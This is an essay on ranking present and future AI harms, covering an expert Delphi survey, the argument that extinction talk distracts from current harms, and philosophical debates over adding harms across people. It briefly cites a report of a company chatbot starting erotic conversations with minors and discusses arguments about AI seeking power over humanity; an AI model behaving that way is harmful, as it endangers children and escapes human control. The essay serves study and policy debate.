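# Can the Harms of Present and Future AI Be Added Up and Ranked?

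## What a single ranking of AI harms assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people, and many researchers expect it to do much worse later. Criminals use cloned voices to defraud people, and automated hiring and lending systems treat some groups worse than others. Feared future harms include engineered pandemics, a lasting concentration of political power, and human extinction after people lose control of advanced AI systems. Governments, companies and philanthropic funders cannot fully address all of these harms, so they compare them, at least implicitly, whenever they set a budget. The comparison is difficult because the harms differ in kind, likelihood, timing and the number of people they affect. Part of the difficulty is factual, since nobody knows how AI will develop. The rest is philosophical, and moral philosophers debated most of the questions involved long before anyone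 applied them to AI.

### A ranking by 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. For each risk in their own field, the experts estimated the probability of each of five levels of severity by 2030, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. They made one set of estimates for a "business as usual" future, with no new measures against AI risks, and another for a future with pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

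The team described every level for ten kinds of harm. Three of the ten run as follows, slightly shortened:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
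| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Under business as usual, these five risks had the highest mean severity:

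| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

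The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. Even with pragmatic measures, they put none below 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues treat these figures as a summary of what experts believe and warn that the raters have no track record as forecasters and may have volunteered because they were worried. The top five risks are also nearly tied, with only 0.05 points between first and fifth. Sorting those five by their chance of catastrophe moves competitive dynamics from a tie for first to fourth. Readers can switch between the two orders on MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, a web page that presents the study's data.

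Some of the 24 risks are already causing harm. In written comments, one expert cited a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's chatbot guidelines as evidence that the company's AI had started erotic conversations with minors. Another described a formula for estimating kidney function that makes some groups of patients look healthier than they are, so fewer of them get transplants and more die waiting. The expert supposed that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year, then asked what to compare that number with, since the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover. Financial losses are easier to count, but the team had trouble grading them too. It raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. As a result, a loss of $50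 billion no longer fits any level of the scale.

Saeri and colleagues also doubt that the thresholds match across kinds of harm. Authoritarian lock-in is at level 5, alongside a million deaths, but they suggest it might belong nearer to 100 million. Taken literally, the thresholds for money and deaths imply a price of $100,000 per life, an unintended result of adapting them from two earlier harm frameworks. Level 5 also has no upper limit, so an expert who foresees a million deaths gives the same answer as one who foresees everyone's death.

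In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and picked the three that concerned them most. The resulting order differed from the severity ranking. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, for example, came 8th instead of 20th. Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts may worry more about risks outside their own field, or they may care about things that the severity scale does not capture. The study's data don't show which is right. If the second is, the scale leaves out part of what it was meant to measure.

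### Five assumptions

To put every harm in one order, by one number, is to assume five things:

1. Harms of different kinds share a scale.
2. Harms to different people add up.
3. People who may never exist count in the same way as people who already do.
4. The severity of an outcome may be multiplied by its probability.
5. Of any two harms, either one is worse or they are equally bad.

Suppose that AI-enabled fraud takes $1,000 from each of 200 million people. The total loss of $200 billion is level 5 on the Delphi scale, a catastrophe, while the deaths of 900,000 people are only level 4. Presumably nobody on the team would defend ranking the fraud as worse, but the thresholds imply it. This ranking depends on two of the assumptions. The first is that money and lives can be measured on the same scale. People who think some harms are incomparable deny this, because they believe that for some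 pairs of harms, neither is worse and the two are not equally bad either. The second, which philosophers call aggregation, is that losses to different people add up, so that many small losses can outweigh fewer large ones. Critics of aggregation reply that nobody among the 200 million loses anything remotely like a life, and that no single person suffers the total.

The assumption about possible people matters little in the Delphi study, because almost everyone whom AI could harm by 2030 is already alive. Over longer horizons it can matter more than anything else. Extinction would kill some eight billion people and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after them. Those missing lives make extinction worse only if they count. Philosophers with a person-affecting view hold that we are not required to bring happy people into existence for its own sake, so they resist adding the missing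 lives to the total in the usual way.

Multiplying severity by probability gives an expected value. If an option has *n* possible outcomes, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and values *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, then

expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ.

Suppose that repairing a faulty medical system would certainly save 1,000 lives, while a safeguard on an advanced AI system would remove a one-in-a-million chance that all eight billion people die. The safeguard saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so a ranking by expected lives saved puts it first. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) turns this kind of reasoning into a safety rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may ignore it. A familiar worry is that the rule would forbid almost anything if the possible disaster were large enough, however far-fetched it was. Price grants that the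 worry is reasonable but answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. If those probabilities are sound, that is a fair answer about AI, but it doesn't solve the general problem of how to treat huge, far-fetched threats.

The mean severity in the Delphi study is also an expected value, but of level numbers rather than harm. Each level of financial loss is roughly a hundred times the one below it, while the level number rises by only one. Suppose risk A is certain to reach level 4, and risk B has a 60 percent chance of reaching level 5 and a 40 percent chance of reaching level 1. A has a mean severity of 4.0 and B has a mean severity of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, so A ranks higher. But A costs at most $10 billion, while the expected cost of B is at least $60 billion.

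People object to multiplying a harm's size by its probability for different reasons. Some raise a version of the dispute over adding harms, which is whether a tiny chance of death for each of a billion people is as bad as the certain death of a few. For effects that lie centuries ahead, some philosophers doubt that anyone has probabilities reliable enough to use.

The remaining assumption is that every pair of harms has an order. A ranking is complete if, for any two items, one ranks above the other or they tie. It is partial if it leaves some pairs unordered. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) places AI risks on a chart of likelihood against impact, which amounts to a partial ranking. It tentatively marks human extinction through runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and bias and discrimination as extremely likely but lower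 in impact. A risk that is higher on both axes is the greater risk, however one weighs likelihood against impact. Extinction and bias are each higher on one axis, so the chart alone does not order them.

A single score removes such gaps automatically, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The Delphi experts rated the severity of each risk separately, so the complete order of the 24 risks comes from arithmetic, not from anyone comparing every pair. People who think comparison can only ever be partial can accept much of such a list, but they reject the demand that every pair have an order.

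### The worse harm and the one to prevent first

Even a perfect ranking of harms by severity would not settle what to do first. Suppose $10 million would lower the chance of a disaster with a million deaths by a thousandth of a percentage point, saving ten lives in expectation. If the same money would end a practice that kills 50 people, there is a good case for spending it there, although the disaster would be a far worse outcome. Saeri and colleagues say that they asked about danger, not about how well or how cheaply anyone could reduce it.

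The study's two scenarios give some evidence, though not firm evidence, that money spent on competitive dynamics does more good than money spent on environmental harm. With pragmatic measures, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by ten percentage points, to 7 percent, one of the largest falls in the study. Environmental harm was not among the risks with the largest falls, and the experts put its chance of catastrophe at 12 percent even with the measures in place. But risks with higher ratings had more room to fall, and since the team described the measures only briefly, different experts may have imagined different policies.

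Responsibility, like cost, can be a reason to address a lesser harm before a worse one. A government whose own software wrongly cuts off people's benefits may owe those people a remedy before it tries to prevent a weapon that a stranger might build, even if it agrees that the weapon would do more harm. An expected value calculation leaves out this kind of reason unless someone includes it in the values.

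### The distraction argument

Many critics of the attention to extinction make a claim about priority of this sort. They say that talk of extinction crowds out work on the harms that AI causes today. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, gathered the argument from the popular media, where its sources include a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, and put it into premises. They understand existential risk mainly as the risk of human extinction. According to the argument, talk of this risk has four effects:

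- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate the debate on public policy while they argue for self-regulation;
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- political leaders concentrate on laws for AI that does not exist yet.

Another premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms of today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so whether the argument succeeds depends on whether they are true.

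For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They think the release of ChatGPT explains both the alarm about extinction and the growth in funding for generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. On legislation, they point to California, where the governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also reject the premise that these effects would distract from present harms, because attention to one risk does not always reduce attention to another. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", but grant that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias and toxic content from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

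The evidence that present harms kept receiving attention is a good reply to the claim that concern about extinction has stopped people from discussing them. It is a weaker reply to the claim that this concern has reduced the attention they get, because it does not show how much they would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

An experiment can get closer to that comparison. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes,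 how likely the outcomes were and how great their impact would be.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the latter rise was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. But in the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction (*p* = 0.051). The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this drop; its estimate was a rise of 0.11, indistinguishable from zero. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

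In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They report that public concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting mobilization.

Reading a few headlines about extinction does not seem to make people care less about fraud or bias. But participants in these experiments can raise one rating without lowering another, while a minister with a fixed budget can spend more on one problem only by spending less on others. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same reservation. It counts the experiments against a simple version of the argument about individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Much of the critics' worry is about institutions,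 and a survey of headline readers cannot settle whether that worry is justified. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a UK House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. It adds a complaint from the global South that wealthy countries minimize future suffering while ignoring the actual suffering of others.

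### Disagreement about probabilities and about values

People may disagree about a ranking because they estimate probabilities differently or because they hold different values, and no forecast will resolve a difference in values. In the choice between the medical repair and the AI safeguard, someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion, instead of one in a million, expects the safeguard to save eight lives instead of 8,000, and so chooses the repair. Someone else may accept the figure of one in a million and still choose the repair, because 1,000 certain deaths seem to matter more than a tiny chance of many.

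In the dispute about probability, Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the leading arguments do not show that AI agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad adds that such doubts may make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. Thorstad also mentions, but sets aside, the reply that a future without humanity would not be a catastrophe. Either reply could lead a funder to spend less on preventing extinction, but evidence about how AI systems behave could refute only the first.

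In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found that disagreements about extinction and jobs were more often about causes or forecasts than about values. They used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and looked for the root disagreements, those that do not depend on any other. On extinction, 40 percent of the roots concerned causes, 26 percent forecasts and 11 percent values. On jobs, 48 percent concerned forecasts and 7 percent values. Values came up more often on AI companionship, in about a third of the disagreements, because people differed over what a good human relationship is, though the sample was small.

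Better forecasts may not bring most people together on how to rank AI harms, because ranking different harms also depends on values. Two people could share every forecast about extinction and unemployment and still disagree about how many ruined careers, if any, are together as bad as one death. Koçak and colleagues compared people who disagreed about the same risk, so their work doesn't show that values hardly matter when ranking different ones. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable but differ over whether people can keep AI under control.

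## Should harms to different people be added together?

People who disagree about how many ruined careers are as bad as one death may still agree that some number is. If so, they accept aggregation, the adding up of different people's harms. Some philosophers reject aggregation, often citing a case from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) doubted that this judgment matched common moral convictions.

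People who agree with Scanlon may think that no number of small harms is ever worse than one great harm, so the viewers' disappointment is less bad in total than Jones's pain. Or they may think that nobody may leave Jones in pain to prevent the viewers' disappointment, however bad it is in total. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) distinguishes these views. Curing a great many headaches might produce more welfare than saving a life, and it might still be wrong to let someone die for it. Only the first view is a problem for ranking AI harms by severity, but both are problems for ranking which harms to prevent first.

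### The case against adding

Much of the opposition to adding starts from what philosophers call the separateness of persons. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), complained that utilitarians do not take the distinction between persons seriously. It makes sense to accept a painful hour at the dentist for years without toothache, because the person who suffers is also the one who gains. Utilitarians reason the same way about a whole society, where one person may suffer and others gain. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that no larger social being benefits from the sacrifice, because there are only different individuals with their own lives.

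This shows that a sum of harms is not a harm to anybody. It doesn't yet show that the sum is unimportant. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, tried to show that too. Suppose you own a supply of a life-saving drug, and six strangers will die without it. David needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people would say that you ought to save the five. Taurek disagrees, and one of his arguments goes like this:

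1. If the drug belonged to David, he could permissibly save himself instead of the five.
2. If David may do this for himself, anyone without special obligations may do it for him.
3. So you have no duty to save the five.

Taurek also notes that many people would allow you to save David instead of the five if he were your friend. He argues that a real duty to save the five could hardly lapse because you liked David more, which suggests that there is no such duty.

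Taurek's last main argument is about value. If David is told that five deaths would be worse than his one, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would find their own death worse, but David's death would be worse for him, and Taurek cannot make sense of an outcome being worse without being worse for someone. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five and lose one, because the five together are worth more to him. But a person's death matters to him because of what that person loses, and none of the five loses more because the other four also die. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for any of them.

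If Taurek cared equally about all six people, he would flip a coin to give each an even chance. He would do the same with fifty people on one side. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, points out that Taurek is describing what he would do, and probably doesn't think everyone must do the same. But Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, reads him as holding that you must save somebody if it takes little sacrifice, and that you may not save one of the five while letting the other four die for no reason.

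Other critics of adding don't go as far as Taurek but still consider people one at a time. Otsuka (2004), in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, traces this approach from Rawls through Thomas Nagel to Scanlon. In Scanlon's theory, contractualism, we must be able to justify our conduct to each person it affects, and nobody may object on behalf of a group. This leads to pairwise comparison, which compares the loss each person would suffer under one option with the loss each person would suffer under the other, without combining different people's losses. We then choose the option to which the strongest individual objection is weakest. Jones has a stronger objection to an hour of shocks than any viewer has to missing fifteen minutes of football, so this procedure favors sparing Jones however many viewers there are.

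### Parfit's replies

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, argues against Taurek's step from what David may do to what a bystander may do. Most of us think David may save himself because it is his own life. A bystander, who would lose nothing either way, has no such permission. You may similarly save a friend, at least one you love, because that person's death would be a terrible loss to you. Taurek's step also has a strange result. If a man may keep his own arm instead of saving a stranger's life, a bystander may save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek accepts this, though he thinks when the gap between the losses is large enough, even the person facing the smaller loss should accept it to prevent the larger one. Parfit says he can think of no one else who holds such a view.

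Parfit rejects the view that a sum of pain is real only when one person feels all of it. People who add up headaches claim that together they are as bad as a migraine, not that they turn into one. One person can sensibly judge that fifty headaches over the years are worse than one migraine, even though that person never feels all fifty at once. Parfit asks why those who insist that one person feel all the pain don't also insist that the person feel it all at one time, which would make a long illness no worse than its worst moment.

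You might still want to spare one person a day of agony rather than spare any number of others a day of minor pain, because the person in agony would be the worst off. Parfit changes the case so that this isn't true. Yesterday each of the many was in agony and the one person had only minor pain, so whichever side you help now, each person on the other side will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain. He also argues that you can't easily say the agony is the worse outcome. If a thousand of the minor pains would be worse for a single person than the agony, it is odd that no number of them could be worse when they fall on different people.

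Parfit leaves two ways to keep the judgement that we should rescue Jones. One is to agree with Taurek that pains in different lives do not add up. The other is to accept that the minor pains are worse in total, but deny that the side with the worse total always has the most urgent claim. Someone who ranks harms gives up much less by choosing the second, because they can rescue Jones and still believe that a million people in agony is worse than one.

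Parfit ends with an appeal to equality: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek had also appealed to equality, but for the opposite conclusion. Muñoz thinks equality supports neither view, and compares the two to voting rules. Saving the many is like majority rule, while Taurek's view is like unanimity rule, since one dissenter is enough to block any duty to save the others. Both rules treat voters equally, because two voters can swap preferences without changing the result. Muñoz finds Taurek's view extreme, "bordering on incredible", but suspects that no argument from neutral premises can refute it. That may be right, but it is still hard to believe that a rescuer may flip a coin between saving one life and saving a billion.

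### The extra person who breaks a tie

Frances Kamm and Scanlon tried to show, without adding anything up, that you must save the larger group. Doggett explains their argument with three patients. If only Alan needs your medicine, you must give it to him. If Bob also needs it and you can save only one of them, you may save either. Then Christine arrives, and you learn that Bob needs only half the medicine, so the other half would save her. If you may still save Alan, her arrival does not change what you may do, and she can complain that you are giving her life no weight. Kamm and Scanlon conclude that Bob's claim balances Alan's and that Christine's breaks the tie. Kamm (2005) responds to Otsuka's criticism in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, where she returns to what balancing and tie-breaking mean.

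Doggett answers that Christine does make a difference on Taurek's view, because you are now allowed to save her and must do so if you save Bob. Zhang adds that she would also make a difference in a weighted lottery, which would give her and Bob a two-in-three chance of being saved. The argument also treats a billion people against one the same as two against one, though the case for saving the billion seems far stronger. Scanlon later wrote that he had been "under no illusion" that he "had solved the problem of aggregation".

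Muñoz describes another argument from Kamm. Saving Bob and Christine is better than saving only Bob, because it is better for Christine and worse for no one. Saving only Bob is exactly as good as saving Alan. Therefore, saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Alan. Muñoz replies that Taurek can reject the second step, because even if neither death is worse than the other, they are losses to different people and so are not interchangeable. In *Don't Count on Taurek*, Cohen argues that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices and that this is a good reason to reject it.

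Even if the tie-break works, it applies only when there is a tie. One person's lost leg does not tie with another person's death, so a million lost legs would not outweigh the death. Scanlon could let several lost legs together tie with a death, but he would then have to explain why several million headaches could not. He suggests that smaller harms count only if they are serious enough to be relevant to the larger one. Philosophers call this view limited aggregation, and they disagree about whether it is coherent.

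### From one death to many headaches

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that even headaches can outweigh a death. Hardly anyone thinks that one mildly sprained ankle is worse than billions of mild headaches. Enough sprains, in turn, are worse than one broken ankle. Norcross continues up the scale until he reaches a mutilation so serious that, if enough people suffered it, the result would be worse than one death. Starting from the top, the argument is:

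1. Some number of mutilations is worse than one death.
2. Some larger number of slightly lesser harms is worse than those mutilations.
3. The same holds at every further step, down through broken and sprained ankles to mild headaches.
4. Whenever A is worse than B, and B in turn is worse than C, A is also worse than C.
5. So some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

The fourth line is the premise that "worse than" is transitive. Without it, each comparison links a harm only to its neighbour on the scale, so we can't conclude anything about how headaches compare with death.

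The number of headaches needed to outweigh one death could be enormous. If the argument had ten steps, and each needed a hundred times as many victims as the last, the number would be 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, which is more than ten billion headaches for every person alive. You could accept the argument and still think one death is worse than a headache for everyone on Earth.

Someone who rejects the conclusion can reject a step in the chain. Dorsey (2009) argues from an account of human well-being that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life. Norcross argues that if the chain breaks at death, one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. If it breaks lower down, some lesser injury is worse than any number of slightly milder injuries, which he finds even harder to believe.

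Others, such as Larry Temkin, deny that "worse than" is transitive. Norcross discusses Temkin's argument, which is based on an example by Stuart Rachels. Temkin compares a very long life that contains two years of excruciating torture with a similar life that contains four years of torture almost as intense. The second life seems worse. Each further step doubles the duration and slightly reduces the pain, and each life seems worse than the one before. After 24 steps, the pain is only that of a hangnail but lasts more than 32 million years. If "worse than" is transitive, the hangnail life is worse than the life with two years of torture. Temkin thinks the hangnail life is plainly better, so he rejects transitivity.

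Norcross doubts that anyone has reliable intuitions about 32 million years. Two years out of 32 million is proportionally like 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years. Temkin suggests that twelve steps might be enough, since twelve small steps take us across the colours from red to violet. The last life would then be only 8,192 years long. Norcross answers that we can't learn from colours how much longer a milder pain must last to be worse.

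Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer is about what a person prefers. A man wears a device that causes more pain at higher settings. It has 1,001 settings, and he gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by one. He never feels the difference between one setting and the next, so he always accepts, but at the top he would give back all the money to return to zero. Norcross replies that some of the steps must make him less comfortable, whether he notices or not, because he is screaming by the top setting and wasn't at zero.

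Giving up transitivity is a serious problem for anyone who wants a ranking. Norcross imagines a driver who can send a runaway trolley down one of three tracks, causing one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the death is less bad than the broken legs, the broken legs are less bad than the headaches, and the headaches are less bad than the death, then whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better. A funder who judged these harms this way could compare any two of them but could not rank all three.

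Norcross also argues that the conclusion is less shocking than it sounds, because most of us already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many American lives each year, but journeys would take longer, and few people think the government is obliged to impose it. Norcross finds no moral difference between declining to impose the limit and killing an innocent person to prevent a vast number of headaches. Killing may be worse than letting die, but he denies that one killing could be worse than letting everyone die. Nor does it matter that nobody can say in advance who will die on the roads, since a governor who bombed a city without knowing who was in it would be no less guilty. Drivers may choose to take the risk, but children in the back seat and people who die from the extra pollution do not.

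*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) makes a similar point using risks. Most people think one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would mean five deaths on average. They also think those small risks are better than five million headaches. By transitivity, one death is better than five million headaches. A critic can answer that each of us accepts small risks for our own benefit, so we are not weighing anyone's death against other people's convenience. Whether that answer works depends on whether we owe people a justification for the risk or for the death it causes.

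### Three test cases

Suppose a rescuer can either save one person from death or prevent the harms to the other side.

| View | One death or two deaths | One death or 1,000 lost limbs | One death or a billion minor annoyances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Save the two | Save the limbs, if losing one is more than a thousandth as bad as dying | Prevent the annoyances, if each is more than a billionth as bad as dying |
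| Taurek | Save either | Save either | Probably save the one |
| Pairwise comparison | Save either | Save the one | Save the one |
| Pairwise comparison with a tie-break | Save the two | Save the one | Save the one |
| Adding without transitivity | Save the two | Save the limbs | Save the one |

Someone with forty years to live has about 1.26 billion seconds left, so if we measure the loss in time, a billionth of a death is about 1.3 seconds of life. An annoyance at least as bad as losing that much time passes the threshold, and a slow web page might be bad enough. Full aggregation therefore usually implies that the rescuer should let the person die.

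Many people would save the two, save the limbs, and still refuse to let someone die to prevent the annoyances. Of the views in the table, only adding without transitivity gives all three answers, and it may leave the rescuer with circular preferences. Limited aggregation is meant to give the same answers by counting the limbs and ignoring the annoyances.

### Small AI harms to millions

AI could do a great deal of damage through many small harms, as in the fraud that costs 200 million people $1,000 each. People who refuse to add harms to different people can still say that the fraud wrongs every victim and that the government should stop it if nothing more serious takes priority. They can point to the victims who needed the $1,000 for rent, and compare those losses with other serious ones. They can also add up the harms to one person. Someone whom automated hiring systems reject two hundred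 times may suffer one large harm, and the separateness of persons is no objection to counting it. Small effects can also combine to cause a large one. If false stories each mislead voters only slightly but together bring an authoritarian to power, each citizen may lose a great deal.

People who compare harms only pairwise cannot say that the $200 billion total makes the fraud any more urgent. If a regulator could prevent either the entire fraud or one stranger's permanent paralysis, and no fraud victim would suffer anything as bad, pairwise comparison would favour preventing the paralysis. On this view, the number of victims matters only in easy cases, such as when a rule protects all 200 million people instead of half of them and makes nobody worse off.

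Mass death raises the same difficulty. Saeri and colleagues rate over a million deaths as worse than a hundred, but on Taurek's view no one in the larger disaster loses more than a life. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, asks what this means for a philanthropist choosing between malaria nets and research on AI alignment. The usual longtermist case for alignment research rests on the vast number of future people it might benefit, but that number doesn't strengthen the case if benefits to different people can't be added together. Moreno concludes that a strict refusal to add probably favours the near and medium term, partly because our help is more likely to make a difference to any one person then.

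Governments may have a reason to count victims that even Taurek could accept. He imagines a Coast Guard captain who can sail to the many people at the north end of a volcanic island or to the few in the south. The ship belongs to all the islanders. If none of them knew where they would be when the volcano erupted, each would agree to a policy of saving the larger group, because it gives everyone the best chance of rescue. The captain can follow that policy without claiming that more deaths are worse. Taxpayers might accept a similar policy for AI disasters that could strike anyone. But Taurek notes that people who already live in the south would see that the policy does not give them an equal chance. The patients in the kidney case, where a faulty formula overestimates their kidney function, are in much the same position. A policy of always helping the larger group might never help them,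 and they could know that before agreeing to it.

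## When smaller harms may be counted against larger ones

Many people think that enough serious harms can outweigh a death, but that no number of minor ones can. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey in which 532 people compared saving one young adult's life with preventing some number of lesser harms. Of these, 64 percent thought that preventing enough cases of paraplegia should take priority over saving the life, but that preventing mild, day-long headaches never should. Another 31 percent would always save the life, and 4 percent thought that preventing enough cases of either harm should take priority. The respondents were mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, so they may not be typical even of philosophers. Voorhoeve also reviewed earlier studies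 and found imperfect evidence that a substantial share of people share the majority's view.

Limited aggregation is an attempt to turn these judgments into a rule. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, set out an influential version, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when you cannot satisfy all of them.
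3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it.
5. You should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

Under Voorhoeve's rule, you find the strongest claim, discard any claims too weak to be relevant to it, and add up the rest. Voorhoeve states the rule for natural harms and for choices whose results are certain. AI harms are rarely natural or certain, so applying the rule to them extends it.

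### How far people may favour themselves

Voorhoeve sets the crucial threshold in the fourth clause by asking when someone may avoid a smaller harm to themselves instead of saving a stranger from a larger one. Suppose you are about to become paraplegic, a stranger is dying, and you own the only medicine, which can cure just one of you. Voorhoeve thinks you may cure yourself, though saving the stranger would be admirable, so paraplegia is relevant to death. If you faced only a headache, you would have to give the stranger the medicine, so headaches are not relevant to death.

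Taurek argued that if people may save themselves, a bystander may save them too. Voorhoeve starts from a similar point but concludes only that what you may do for yourself determines whether your claim counts. One person's claim to be spared paraplegia is still outweighed by another's claim to be saved from death, because it is weaker, and it takes many such claims together to outweigh the death.

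In *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, Steuwer adds that when only one side has relevant claims, everyone can agree on what to do. Even the people with headaches must accept that the dying person comes first. None of them could justify putting their own headache ahead of that person's life, so they can hardly complain when someone with no special attachment to them also puts the dying person first.

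Voorhoeve's test makes the threshold depend on how much morality demands of us. If we could never favour ourselves, only claims as strong as the strongest would be relevant, and we would again compare people one by one, using numbers to break ties. If we could favour ourselves without limit, every claim would be relevant, and enough headaches would again outweigh a life. Most people's views fall between these extremes, but they disagree about how far we may favour ourselves. Someone who thinks you must give up your career to save a stranger will deny that any number of lost careers can outweigh a death.

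John Halstead objects that this is an ad hoc way to get the answers people already want. Voorhoeve replies that moral principles normally gain support from the judgments they explain, and that the distinction between claims we may and may not press has some appeal of its own. So the test gives people who already think harms should only sometimes be added a reason to draw the line in a particular place, but it does not prove that view.

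### A choice from every menu, but no fixed list

Suppose a regulator can fix only one of three faulty AI systems. The first will cause one death, the second will destroy the livelihoods of 20 people, and the third will waste a day for each of 1,000 people. Suppose also that the claim against death has a strength of 100, each claim against losing a livelihood has a strength of 15, and each claim against losing a day has a strength of 2. A claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim.

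| Harms the regulator could prevent | Total relevant claims | Harm to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Death or lost livelihoods | 100 against 300 | Lost livelihoods |
| Lost livelihoods or lost days | 300 against 2,000 | Lost days |
| Death or lost days | 100 against 0 | Death |
| Any one of the three | 100, 300 and 0 | Lost livelihoods |

A lost day counts against a livelihood, because 2 is more than a tenth of 15, but not against a death. In pairwise comparisons, the livelihoods therefore take priority over the death, the lost days over the livelihoods, and the death over the lost days, so no single ranking of the three matches all these results. The regulator can still choose when all three options are available, because the death makes the lost days irrelevant and the livelihoods outweigh the death by 300 to 100. Voorhoeve's rule can thus give a choice from each set of options without giving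 one fixed ranking for all of them.

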